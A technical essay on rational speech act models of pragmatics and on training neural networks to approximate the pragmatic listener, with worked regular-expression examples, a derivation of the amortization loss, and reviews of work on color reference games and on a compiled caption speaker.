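# Amortized neural pragmatic listeners: training one network to approximate rational speech act inference

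## The pragmatic listener and the cost of computing it exactly

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies what people mean beyond what their words literally state. A pragmatic listener is a computer model that infers what a speaker meant from her choice of words over the alternatives available to her. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers cooperate and that listeners work backward from the form of an utterance to its purpose. The rational speech act (RSA) framework expresses Grice's idea mathematically, with a modelled listener who reasons about a modelled speaker who reasons about a simpler listener. Computing this recursion in full is slow for all but small problems, and researchers have since trained neural networks to replace it.

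Most of this work uses a reference game, in which a speaker describes one of several objects and a listener must pick the one she means. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker, who may use only one word, says "blue". Going by literal meaning alone, the listener would consider the two blue objects equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle could have identified it by saying "circle", while no single word identifies the blue square. "Blue" is therefore weak evidence that she means the blue square. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) work through this case in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* and calculate a probability of 0.6 for the blue square.

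*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested whether people reason like this by asking three groups of participants to place bets on such games. The first group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. The second group learned only that the speaker had used some word they did not know, and bet on which object she meant, which measured how much each object stood out on its own. The third group saw an actual word and bet on the object. The second and third groups' bets showed no reliable correlation (r = 0.19), but multiplying the second group's bets by the model's speaker probabilities predicted the third group's bets almost perfectly (r = 0.99). Some of that fit arises because the model is bound to do well wherever the word alone determines the answer. Without those cases, the correlation was still 0.87.

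### Three modelled agents

A hypothesis w is anything the speaker may mean. W is the set of all hypotheses, and U is the set of utterances. The lexicon M is a table with M[u, w] = 1 if utterance u is true of hypothesis w, and 0 if not. The prior P(w) is the probability of hypothesis w before anyone has spoken.

The recursion starts from a literal listener, L0, that uses only the truth of the utterance and the prior:

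$$L_0(w \mid u) = \frac{M[u,w]\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} M[u,w']\,P(w')}$$

With a flat prior, L0 spreads its belief evenly over everything the utterance is true of.

The pragmatic speaker, S1, prefers utterances from which L0 would recover the intended hypothesis:

$$S_1(u \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(w \mid u) - C(u)]\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(w \mid u') - C(u')]\big)}$$

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length. Alpha is the speaker's rationality. When alpha is high, she nearly always picks the best utterance available, and when it is near zero, she picks almost at random among the true ones. The sum over u' in the denominator runs over the alternatives, meaning the other things she could have said, and all of the pragmatic reasoning depends on it. Scontras and colleagues show that the numerator splits into three factors that match three of Grice's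 maxims: the utterance is true, is consistent with few hypotheses, and has a low cost.

The pragmatic listener, L1, applies Bayes' rule to S1:

$$L_1(w \mid u) = \frac{S_1(u \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} S_1(u \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

This last formula gives the exact posterior distribution. The literal meanings in the lexicon affect L1 only through the speaker.

The recursion can continue beyond this level. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) defines it for any depth, with each new speaker reasoning about the listener one level down. But there is little evidence that people reason more deeply. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviews several experiments in which participants performed at chance once a game needed more levels, and one in which about 15% of participants seemed to succeed.

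### Four strings and four regular expressions

Programming by example can be described as the same game. A user gives a system a few examples of what a program should do, and the system finds the program. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) treats the user as the speaker, the examples as utterances and the possible programs as hypotheses. Nobody has to write the lexicon by hand, because running every program on every example fills it in.

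Their small illustration uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of characters and reject others. The pattern `0{1}` matches a single 0. `0+1{1}` matches one or more 0s followed by exactly one 1. `0{2}1+` matches exactly two 0s followed by one or more 1s. `0+1*`, the loosest of the four, matches one or more 0s followed by any number of 1s, including none. The user can offer one of four strings, and the lexicon is:

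| M | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Take a flat prior, no costs and alpha = 1. Dividing each row by its sum gives L0:

| L0 | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
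| 001 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each column of L0 by its sum gives S1. Each column now shows how often a user with that pattern in mind would offer each string:

| S1 | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 001 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

And dividing each row of S1 by its sum, which the last column gives, produces L1:

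| L1 | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` | Row sum in S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| 001 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 1.54 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |

Two patterns match the string 01, `0+1{1}` and `0+1*`. L0 gives each a probability of 0.5, but L1 gives `0+1{1}` 0.74 and `0+1*` 0.26 because it accounts for what else the user could have typed. A user who means `0+1*` types 01 only about a fifth of the time, since she could type 00, which no other pattern matches. A user who means `0+1{1}` can only choose 01 or 001, and 01 is the better choice because it matches one other pattern while 001 matches two. She is therefore 2.8 times as likely to type 01 as a user who means `0+1*`.

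That ratio also determines how strong a prior must be to change L1's choice. If the prior probability that a user wants `0+1*` were more than 2.8 times that of `0+1{1}`, and the prior were applied only at L1, L1 would choose `0+1*` instead.

Raising alpha to 2 increases L1's belief in `0+1{1}` from 0.74 to 0.82, and raising it to 4 increases the belief to 0.94. When the speaker is more reliable, L1 can infer more from the strings she didn't choose. As alpha approaches zero, the belief levels off at two thirds, because even a speaker who picks true strings at random has four to choose from for `0+1*` and only two for `0+1{1}`.

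The list of alternatives matters about as much as either setting. Removing 00 from the table, so that the user could not have typed it, lowers L1's belief in `0+1{1}` from 0.74 to 0.62, even though the string she typed and the patterns stay the same. With four strings, the modeller can decide what belongs on the list, but there is no settled account of which alternatives a listener considers in real language. Goodman and Frank list this among the framework's open questions.

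### What the framework was built to explain

RSA began as a theory of human understanding, and its first successes were with implicatures, inferences that go beyond a sentence's literal meaning. "Some of the letters had checks inside" suggests that not all of them did, because a speaker who knew they all did would have said so. This inference depends on what the speaker knows. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment that varied whether the speaker had opened all of the letters, and a version of the model with an uncertain speaker predicted how participants' interpretations shifted.

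Some cases need more machinery. In the four tables above, L1 has a zero wherever M has one, and this is no accident of the example: *(RSA)^2* (2025), which extends the framework to figurative language, includes a proof that standard RSA always gives zero probability to meanings the literal semantics rules out. For regular expressions that is what one wants, since a pattern that rejects the user's string cannot be the one she meant (unless she mistyped). For someone who complains that her kettle cost a thousand dollars it is hopeless. The usual repair lets the listener infer something about the speaker along with the meaning. In the kettle case the unknown is her topic, which may be the price or may be her annoyance at the price. The formula for L1 then gains a variable s for the type of speaker:

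$$L_1(w, s \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid w, s)\,P(s)\,P(w)$$

The repair works, but it also enlarges the space over which the listener must sum.

RSA assumes an idealized speaker. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (Monroe and Potts, 2015) notes that real people say more than they need to, or less, or are ambiguous without noticing. Asked to pick out a man whom the word "beard" alone would identify, they may well describe his sweater too. Habit explains part of this, and so does caution about whether the listener will draw the intended inference. Defenders of RSA can reply that the framework describes what listeners assume about speakers, and listeners may assume speakers are more rational than they are. I think that reply is fair for psychology, but an engineer who builds a listener for real users has to care about how those users talk.

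Goodman and Frank call the framework a "computational-level description", the neuroscientist David Marr's term for an account of what a system computes that leaves open how it does so. The framework therefore doesn't imply that people carry out these sums in their heads. Many different procedures could yield the same posterior, and Goodman and Frank say it is unclear which would match the speed of human understanding. That gap is tolerable in a theory of competence, but a system that has to answer a waiting user needs a fast procedure.

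### Several utterances in a row

Users rarely stop at one example. They type a string, look at the system's guess and type another. Incremental RSA extends the recursion to such sequences. Each new utterance rules out the hypotheses that do not fit it, so the table shrinks as the conversation goes on, and the speaker makes a fresh choice at every step from the alternatives as they then stand. S1 becomes a product of these choices:

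$$S_1(u_1,\dots,u_n \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L_0(w \mid u_1,\dots,u_i)}{\sum_{u'} L_0(w \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1},u')}$$

L1 applies Bayes' rule to the whole product, as before.

Suppose the user types 01 and then 001. After 01, only `0+1{1}` and `0+1*` remain. Both match 001, so L0 still assigns each a probability of 0.5. L1 also considers what else the user could have typed at the second step. A user who means `0+1{1}` can offer only 001 or 01 again (if the rules allow repeats), and the two are equally good, so she types 001 with probability 0.5. A user who means `0+1*` could end the game with either 0 or 00, so she types 001 with probability of only 1/6. Multiplying the probabilities for the two steps gives 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for the first user and 0.21 × 0.17 = 0.036 for the second. The probability L1 assigns to `0+1{1}` therefore rises from 0.74 to 0.89, because the user has now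 passed up two chances to show that the final 1 is optional.

The order of the examples makes a small difference. The same two strings give 0.90 when typed as 001 and then 01, because the order changes which alternatives the speaker faces at each step. She also never plans ahead in this model, and chooses each string to be informative at that step, whatever she may intend to say next.

### Counting the operations

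To see what L1 costs, start from the last formula for a single utterance and work down. Normalizing L1 takes a sum over every hypothesis. Each term in that sum needs a value of S1, whose denominator runs over every utterance. Each of those terms needs a value of L0, whose denominator runs over every hypothesis again. With |W| hypotheses and |U| utterances, the work is on the order of

$$|W|^2 \times |U|$$

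and Pu and colleagues give the same figure, multiplied by ℓ when the user supplies ℓ utterances. One of the two domains in which they replay earlier users' examples consists of grid patterns generated by a small programming language. It has 17,976 distinct programs and 343 possible examples, which comes to about 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations for one answer to one example. A machine that does a billion such operations a second would keep the user waiting for nearly two minutes. By the standards of program synthesis this is a small domain.

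The squared term makes exact L1 slow to compute as the space of programs grows. When Pu and colleagues enlarged a domain of regular expressions from 350 patterns to 3,500, that term alone increased a hundredfold, and they judged exact L1 too slow for live interaction in the larger domain.

With caching, single-example queries take much less computation than the naive figure suggests. The row sums of M are the same for every query, so they can be computed once and stored. The full table for the grid domain has about 6.2 million cells, which an ordinary computer can hold, and three passes over it would answer every possible one-example query. One table is not enough for sequences of examples, because each combination of earlier examples leaves its own set of surviving programs and so needs its own table. There are 58,653 different pairs among 343 examples and about 6.7 million triples, though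 many of them fit no program at all.

Pu's earlier work on the same kind of system, *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), relied heavily on precomputation to make inference much faster than the naive calculation. It used version space algebras, which compactly represent and manipulate large sets of programs without handling them one at a time, and stored intermediate results for reuse. The method still required complete lists of programs and examples, and the paper acknowledges that state-of-the-art synthesizers work where no such lists exist. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (2022) likewise concludes that considering every alternative program is intractable outside simple domains.

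For ordinary language, nobody can even list the utterances in U. Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *Colors in Context*, collected 53,365 utterances from pairs of people playing a reference game with three color patches. One player wrote "drab green not the bluer one". No modeller would have put that phrase on a list, and the number of such phrases grows exponentially with the length allowed. Without a length limit, U may be infinite, and then there is in general no exact way to compute the denominator of S1, because it is a sum over infinitely many utterances.

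Monroe and colleagues got around this with the standard shortcut, sample-and-rerank. They trained one neural network to interpret color descriptions, replacing L0 and the lexicon, and another to produce them. For each of the three colors in view, they sampled eight descriptions from the second network. They added the description the human had written and ran the recursion as if these 25 utterances were the only possible ones. They did this eight times and averaged the results to reduce noise. On their development data, accuracy rose from 83.30% for the literal network to 83.95% for the pragmatic listener (their L2), a small but statistically significant gain.

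The shortcut's weakness is that its result depends on which alternatives are sampled. If the literal network would pick the wrong color for every sampled description of some color, the pragmatic listener treats that color as inherently hard to describe and raises its probability. Monroe and colleagues found cases where this corrected an error, as when the network took "blue" to mean a bright cyan and the recursion shifted its choice to the plainer blue that the speaker meant. When the hard-to-describe color is one of the wrong ones, the same step makes the listener more likely to choose it, which they think is a likely reason the overall gain was so small. Sampling also requires computation at test time rather than during training, because the system has to draw and score a new set of alternatives for every description it reads.

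## What it means to amortize a pragmatic listener

An amortized listener does its heavy computation in advance. Its designer trains a network on many utterances, each paired with the hypothesis a modelled speaker used it to convey. The trained network then maps a new utterance to a distribution q(w | u) over hypotheses in one pass, without listing alternatives or running the recursion.

The word "amortize" comes from accounting, where it means writing off an asset's initial cost gradually. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) reviews the use of the idea in statistics, where the initial work is training a neural network that can then be reused on new data. One of its examples is a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. Similarly, a synthesizer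 with many users has to solve the same kind of inference problem for every example they type.

### Reuse in human reasoning

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used the term "amortized inference" for algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer many later queries quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) proposed that people do something similar. Most inference algorithms are memoryless, meaning that they process every query from scratch, even one they have already answered. People don't seem to work this way. Someone who has found the dalmatian in a photograph of black and white blotches recognizes it immediately the next time.

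To test the proposal, Gershman and Goodman showed 146 people a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defected with probability 0.5. Each of the other officers defected with probability 0.7 if their superior did, and 0.3 otherwise. Participants learned what some of the officers had done, guessed whether another would defect, and rated their confidence. Answering one of the questions was an intermediate step in answering a harder one, and half the participants saw the easier question first. Answers to the easier question predicted answers to the harder one in that group (r = 0.28), but not in the group that saw the harder question first (r = −0.11, not statistically significant). In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster, relative to a control question, when the easier one had come before it.

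The effects are modest, and in both experiments the difference between the two orders only narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. They suggest that people reuse inferences, but the experiments looked for simple caching, in which a person stores an answer and retrieves it later. The precomputed tables of the early program synthesizers are closer to caching than a trained network is. A network has to answer for utterances and contexts that were not in its training data, so it stores a function rather than individual answers.

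### The loss and its minimum

The usual recipe for training an amortized listener has three steps. Draw a hypothesis w from the prior, draw an utterance u from S1 for that hypothesis, and adjust the network to reduce −log q(w | u). This quantity, the loss, is zero when the network is certain of the right hypothesis and grows without limit as the probability it gives to that hypothesis approaches zero. Averaged over all the pairs that the speaker might produce, the loss is

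$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_{w} P(w) \sum_{u} S_1(u \mid w)\,\big[-\log q(w \mid u)\big]$$

L1 does not appear in this formula, but Bayes' rule brings it in. The probability of drawing a particular pair is the same in either order:

$$P(w)\,S_1(u \mid w) = P(u)\,L_1(w \mid u), \qquad P(u) = \sum_{w'} P(w')\,S_1(u \mid w')$$

Here P(u) is how often the speaker produces u overall. In other words, picking a hypothesis and letting S1 describe it gives the same pairs, in the same proportions, as picking an utterance and sampling its meaning from L1. Substituting the right-hand side into the loss, then adding and subtracting log L1, splits it in two:

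$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_{u} P(u)\,H\big[L_1(\cdot \mid u)\big] \;+\; \sum_{u} P(u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[L_1(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid u)\big]$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty that L1 itself still has after hearing the utterance. KL is the divergence from L1 to the network,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[L_1\,\|\,q\big] = \sum_w L_1(w \mid u)\,\log\frac{L_1(w \mid u)}{q(w \mid u)}$$

which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

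*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves this identity for networks that predict a missing label from the rest of a data set. *Attention for Inference Compilation* (2019) states it for probabilistic programs, and *GenSBI* (2026) uses the same objective for scientific simulators. None of this work is about language, but the proof needs only a prior and a likelihood, so it also applies when the likelihood is S1.

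The entropy term does not depend on the network, so reducing the loss means reducing the KL divergence, and the loss is lowest when the network matches L1 exactly. The network can learn L1's probabilities even though no training pair contains a probability. Each pair records only what a user typed and wanted, such as 01 and `0+1{1}`, or 01 and `0+1*`. Among simulated users who type 01, about 74% want `0+1{1}`, and the network must match that proportion to minimize its loss. The pragmatic reasoning comes from how the speaker chooses strings, so the network does not need a speaker or listener inside it.

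The saving comes from never having to compute L1. Drawing an utterance from S1 for one program requires L0's value for that program under each possible example, which takes about |W| × |U| operations. In the grid domain that is 6.2 million operations, compared with 1.1 × 10¹¹ for an exact answer. On this naive count, which excludes training the network, simulating a million pairs takes as many operations as computing 56 exact answers. Müller and colleagues stress that their method requires only the ability to draw samples, whereas standard ways of approximating a posterior require formulas for probabilities or densities.

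The frequency of each hypothesis in the training data acts as the prior. If three times as many users wanted `0+1*` as wanted `0+1{1}`, and they still chose strings as before, the best network would answer the string 01 with `0+1*`. A designer who samples hypotheses uniformly for convenience is therefore choosing a flat prior.

The loss weights each utterance by P(u), so an utterance that S1 never produces does not constrain q. Two networks can both minimize the loss and still give opposite answers to such an utterance. If alpha is finite, S1 gives every true utterance on its list a nonzero probability, but an utterance that occurs once in ten million draws will probably be missing from a training set of a million.

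The direction of the divergence also matters when a network cannot match L1 exactly. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues explain that minimizing the KL divergence from L1 to q produces approximations that are too spread out and cover all the likely answers. Minimizing it from q to L1 tends to produce approximations that are too narrow and settle on a single answer. A listener trained by the recipe above should therefore spread its probability too widely, which is probably the better fault in a system that can show several candidates or ask for another example. Minimizing in the opposite direction also requires the value of S1 for each pair, which samples alone do not provide.

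### A literal network on the four strings

The regular-expression example is small enough to show both parts of the loss. Suppose a network learns which patterns match which strings and nothing more, so that its answers are those of L0. With a flat prior and alpha = 1, its losses compare with L1's as follows, in nats:

| String | Share of messages | Loss of L1 | Loss of literal network | Difference |
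|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.204 | 0.576 | 0.693 | 0.117 |
| 0 | 0.304 | 0.466 | 0.693 | 0.227 |
| 001 | 0.386 | 0.851 | 1.099 | 0.247 |
| 00 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.587 | 0.775 | 0.188 |

L1's average loss of 0.587 is the entropy term, and no listener can achieve a lower average loss with these speakers. The literal network's loss is higher by 0.188, which is the average KL divergence from L1 to L0. Most of the difference comes from the strings 0 and 001. The difference is zero for 00 because only one pattern matches that string.

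The 0.19-nat gap corresponds to a large difference in accuracy. If each listener picks the pattern it considers most likely and breaks ties at random, L1 is right 76% of the time and the literal network 49%.

The loss alone does not show how good a network is. Here a loss of 0.60 would be nearly perfect, because the minimum, which is the entropy of L1, is 0.587. In a domain too large for exact inference, the minimum is unknown because calculating it requires L1. The difference between two networks' losses still equals the difference between their divergences from L1, so a designer can tell which network is closer to L1 and by how much, but not how far either one is from it.

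### Soft labels from an exact listener

If the designer can run the exact recursion offline, they can compute L1's full distribution for an utterance and train the network directly to reproduce it. This target is called a soft label because it spreads probability over several hypotheses, whereas a simulated pair contains only one. Training on soft labels is a form of distillation. For each utterance, the loss is again the entropy of L1 plus the KL divergence from L1 to q, so the best network is the same.

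Soft labels contain less noise than simulated pairs. A thousand simulated pairs would include about 204 uses of the string 01, and the share of those in which the speaker meant `0+1{1}` would typically miss the true value of 0.737 by about 0.03. One soft label gives the true value, but producing it requires an exact query.

With soft labels, the designer also chooses which utterances the teacher labels. Pu and colleagues use an exact L1 as the teacher and record how it ranks the programs that fit a series of examples. They reason that arbitrary examples would not resemble what users type, so they build a series for each program by adding, at each step, the example with the highest probability under S1.

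With simulated pairs, it would be a mistake to always use the speaker's most probable string for each pattern. In the four-string table, that string is different for every pattern: 0 for `0{1}`, 01 for `0+1{1}`, 001 for `0{2}1+` and 00 for `0+1*`. A network trained on those pairs would learn to assign probability 1 to `0+1{1}` when given 01. An exact L1 that labels the same four strings would still assign that pattern 0.74, because a string's label does not depend on how the string was chosen. With exact labels, the choice of strings changes only how much weight each error receives, so a designer can include strings that S1 seldom produces.

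### Where the error comes from

A trained listener can differ from the exact posterior because its teacher was approximate, its network lacks capacity, or it had too little training data.

In large domains, the simulated speaker that generates the training data often only approximates S1, because designers have to sample the alternatives. If the simulated speaker in the small example never considers 00, the probability that the network assigns to `0+1{1}` after the string 01 will converge on 0.62 instead of 0.74. Averaged over the full S1's messages, the error on the three strings that the network trained on adds about 0.02 nats, and the network's response to 00 could be anything. A larger network or more data from the same speaker would not help. Testing on fresh simulated pairs would not reveal the problem either, because the same speaker would produce them.

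Limited capacity means that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces L1. In the extreme case, a network that ignores the string can do no better than assign each of the four patterns a probability of 0.25. Its loss would be log 4, or 1.386 nats, which is 0.80 above the minimum however long the training lasts. Architecture can matter as well as size. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares transformers with matched networks of a simpler feedforward design on tasks with known posteriors. The transformers, which can relate any part of the input to any other, reached nearly the right level of uncertainty, but the feedforward networks did not.

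The effect of limited data is easiest to see with a learner that only counts how often each string goes with each pattern. For large N, its average divergence from L1 after N simulated pairs is about 2/N nats in the small example, or 0.002 for a thousand pairs. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, likewise expect this part of the error to shrink in proportion to the number of training data sets. With a simulated speaker, generating more data takes only computation. But a counting learner is useless when most series of examples are new, so a real network has to generalize to series it hasn't seen.

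Zammit-Mangion and colleagues use "amortization gap" to mean the error caused by insufficient training or an inflexible network. This definition excludes error from an approximate teacher, because a network can match the wrong target perfectly.

Hülskamp and colleagues also separate the error due to the optimizer. Training may end at a poor solution even when data is plentiful and the network has the capacity for a better one, and they note that neither a larger network nor longer training is guaranteed to fix this. A practical check is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Disagreement between them reveals some of the error without requiring the exact posterior, but the check misses any error that all the networks share, such as one inherited from their teacher.

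### Reranking with neural parts

Several well-known systems combine RSA with neural networks without amortizing the pragmatic listener. The color system of Monroe and colleagues is the standard example of sample-and-rerank. Its data came from 948 games that mixed rounds of three difficulty levels. Human listeners picked the right color in 97% of rounds where the three colors were far apart, 90% where only one distractor resembled the target, and 83% where all three colors were similar.

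Besides the listener network and the pragmatic listener built on it, Monroe and colleagues tested a listener made by applying Bayes' rule to their speaker network, which asks how likely that network would be to produce the description for each color. They then blended the listeners by multiplying weighted powers of their probabilities. The results on their development data were:

| Listener | Accuracy | Perplexity |
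|---|---|---|
| Listener network alone | 83.30% | 1.73 |
| Speaker network with Bayes' rule | 80.51% | 1.59 |
| Sample-and-rerank | 83.95% | 1.51 |
| Listener network + speaker network | 84.72% | 1.47 |
| Listener network + sample-and-rerank | 83.98% | 1.50 |
| All three | 84.84% | 1.45 |
| Human listeners | 90.40% | |

On the test data, the blend of all three raised accuracy from 85.08% to 86.98%, compared with 91.08% for people.

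Training an amortized listener minimizes the average loss −log q, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. Sample-and-rerank reduced the listener network's average loss from about 0.55 to 0.41 nats but raised its accuracy by only 0.65 percentage points, so the recursion did more to correct the network's confidence than to change its first choice.

Adding the speaker network produced the larger gain in accuracy, but much of that gain may have little to do with pragmatics. The listener network turns a description into a region of color space before comparing that region with the available colors, whereas the speaker network takes those colors as input. For "drab green not the bluer one", the listener network assigned more than 99% probability to a yellowish green, which would be a good match if no other colors were present. The speaker network had learned that "drab" suited the greyer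 green in this context, and the listener derived from it assigned 94% probability to the correct color.

Both networks in this system are trained, and they arguably amortize the literal parts of the model. The system still has to compute the pragmatic step for every query, using 192 sampled alternatives for each description.

### Learning through the recursion

Another line of work runs the recursion during training so that the lexicon learned from data suits a pragmatic speaker or listener. Monroe and Potts did this first for a speaker. Their model starts with a simple classifier that scores how well a message fits an object, and builds a modelled listener and a pragmatic speaker on top of it. Every step is differentiable, so training can use the pragmatic speaker's errors to adjust the classifier's weights.

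The model was tested on the TUNA corpus, in which people described one target among seven distractors. It had to reproduce the exact set of attributes that a person had mentioned, such as size, color and type, in 420 trials with furniture and 360 with photographs of people. Standard RSA, with a lexicon fixed by hand, did this in 2.2% of trials, a trained classifier without the recursion in 23.3%, and the full model in 25.3%. Adding the recursion raised accuracy from 17.8% to 22.5% on the photographs of people, but not on furniture, where accuracy went from 28.1% to 27.6%. Most of the improvement over standard RSA thus came from learning what people habitually mention.

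In *Learning from omission*, McDowell and Goodman (2019) applied the same idea to a listener. They reasoned that what a speaker leaves out is evidence about word meanings. If she says "dark blue" instead of the shorter "blue", then "blue" probably applied to one of the distractors as well. A learner that takes this into account learns more from each example.

They trained one set of networks as literal listeners and another set through the full recursion, sampling ten alternatives per object. The first test used the existing color data. The second used a new game with three-by-three grids of colors, for which they collected 10,666 rounds. Average accuracies on the test data, over four training runs, were:

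| Training | Use at test time | Colors | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 86.56% | 54.43% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 86.71% | 54.55% |
| Pragmatic | Pragmatic | 87.71% | 62.00% |

Adding the recursion only at test time made almost no difference, but adding it during training gained about one point on colors and more than seven on grids, where descriptions are longer and have more shorter alternatives. The advantage on colors was also larger when McDowell and Goodman reduced the training data. The networks trained through the recursion learned looser word meanings, which makes sense because the recursion tightens them again during interpretation.

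That is also why this method is not amortization. A network that has learned loose meanings needs the recursion to interpret them correctly, and the system still samples 30 alternatives for each query. The extra computation in training improves accuracy but does not reduce the computation needed per query.

### Training on what people actually said

It is also possible to leave out the modelled speaker and train a listener directly on human games. Each round supplies an utterance and the target that the speaker had to describe, which is all that the loss requires. The derivation goes through unchanged with a human speaker in place of S1. If H(u | w) is the probability that people say u when they mean w, the best network is

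$$q^*(w \mid u) = \frac{H(u \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} H(u \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the optimal predictor is always the posterior of whatever distribution supplies the data. A listener trained on human games therefore approaches the right posterior for the people who played them, and it learns their over-describing and their lapses along with their pragmatics. Monroe and Potts make a similar point about their speaker model, which is "only as rational as that experience supports".

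The two posteriors can differ noticeably. Suppose real users of the four-pattern system chose at random among the strings that fit. Given 01, a network trained on their messages would converge on 0.67 for `0+1{1}`, as L1 does when alpha approaches zero, rather than 0.74.

This makes "literal listener," the usual name for the base network in the color experiments, misleading. Monroe and colleagues use that name, but they trained the network on descriptions by people who were already choosing their words with the other colors in mind. With enough capacity and data, such a network would converge on the posterior for those people, and adding a recursion could only make its predictions worse. The recursion helped, which suggests that the network had not reached that posterior. One likely reason is that it processed the description without access to the other colors, and another is that it had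 only 15,665 rounds of training data.

So choosing between human and simulated speakers is largely a matter of choosing which errors to accept. Human data gives the right target for the people who supplied it, but it is expensive and has to come from the same domain. McDowell and Goodman had 8,453 training rounds for their grids, and their best listener still fell far short of the roughly 93% that people achieved across the whole data set. A simulated speaker can provide millions of examples for a new domain once someone defines the programs and possible utterances. But the network then learns to understand S1, so it will understand real users only to the extent that they choose their words as S1 does.

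## Training on utterances chosen by a reasoning speaker

When S1 has too many alternatives to compute, designers usually generate training data with a substitute speaker. It samples utterances from one network and picks the one that a second network, acting as the listener, is most likely to interpret correctly. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, made an early attempt to train a network on such a speaker's output. They trained a speaker rather than a listener, but with the same aim of getting the benefit of the reasoning without repeating it for every query.

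### The compiled speaker

Andreas and Klein's reference game used pairs of cartoon scenes. The speaker had to write a caption that would let a person pick out the target scene from the pair. The scenes came from a data set of 10,020, each with up to six captions, and they held out 2,000 scenes for development and testing. The captions in the data set described each scene on its own, so they contained no examples of anyone choosing words to rule out another scene.

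From these captions Andreas and Klein trained a literal speaker, which describes a scene without regard to any other, and a listener network, which picks the scene that a caption fits. Their reasoning speaker sampled captions from the literal speaker, S0, and chose the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(u) = S_0(u \mid w)^{0.02} \times L_0(w \mid u)^{0.98}$$

Almost all the weight is on whether the listener would pick the right scene, but the small weight on S0 was enough to keep the captions fluent. Without it, the search tended to find awkward sentences that happened to lead the listener network to the right scene.

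The compiled speaker was meant to replace this search. It took both scenes as input and wrote a caption directly, and its training data were captions that the reasoning speaker had produced for random pairs of scenes. Andreas and Klein then showed captions from all three speakers to people. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Objects that differ | Literal speaker | Compiled speaker | Reasoning speaker |
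|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 44 | 64 |
| 2 | 66 | 72 | 86 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 88 |
| 4 | 78 | 80 | 94 |
| Mean | 66 | 69 | 83 |

The compiled speaker scored three points higher than the literal speaker, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 14 points lower than the speaker it had learned from. On the hardest pairs, its captions did no better than chance. The individual rows should be read with some caution because the development set had only 200 pairs. If each row covers about 50 of them, its percentages have standard errors of up to seven points.

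### A shallow network or easy training pairs

Andreas and Klein offer two explanations. The network may have been too shallow to approximate the reasoning, or the random training pairs may have been too easy for it to learn any reasoning from them.

Two scenes drawn at random have little in common, so almost any true caption identifies the target. The reasoning speaker's captions for such pairs hardly depend on the other scene, and a network that ignores the other scene can nearly reach the lowest possible loss. Because the loss weights each pair by how often it occurs, failures on the rare difficult pairs barely affect training.

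Two experiments that the paper does not report would distinguish between the explanations. The first is to train a much deeper network on the same random pairs. If the problem is that the training pairs are too easy, this network should still fail when the scenes differ by one object. The second is to train the shallow network on pairs that differ by one object. If the problem is that the network is too shallow, it should fail even on these pairs.

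But another of its results suggests that the problem was the pairs. Andreas and Klein also built a speaker whose input listed only the objects in the target that were missing from the other scene. It reached 78% on the full development set and 69% on a set of one-object pairs, compared with 83% and 73% for the reasoning speaker. A simple network could therefore write contrastive captions when its input was limited to the distinctive objects.

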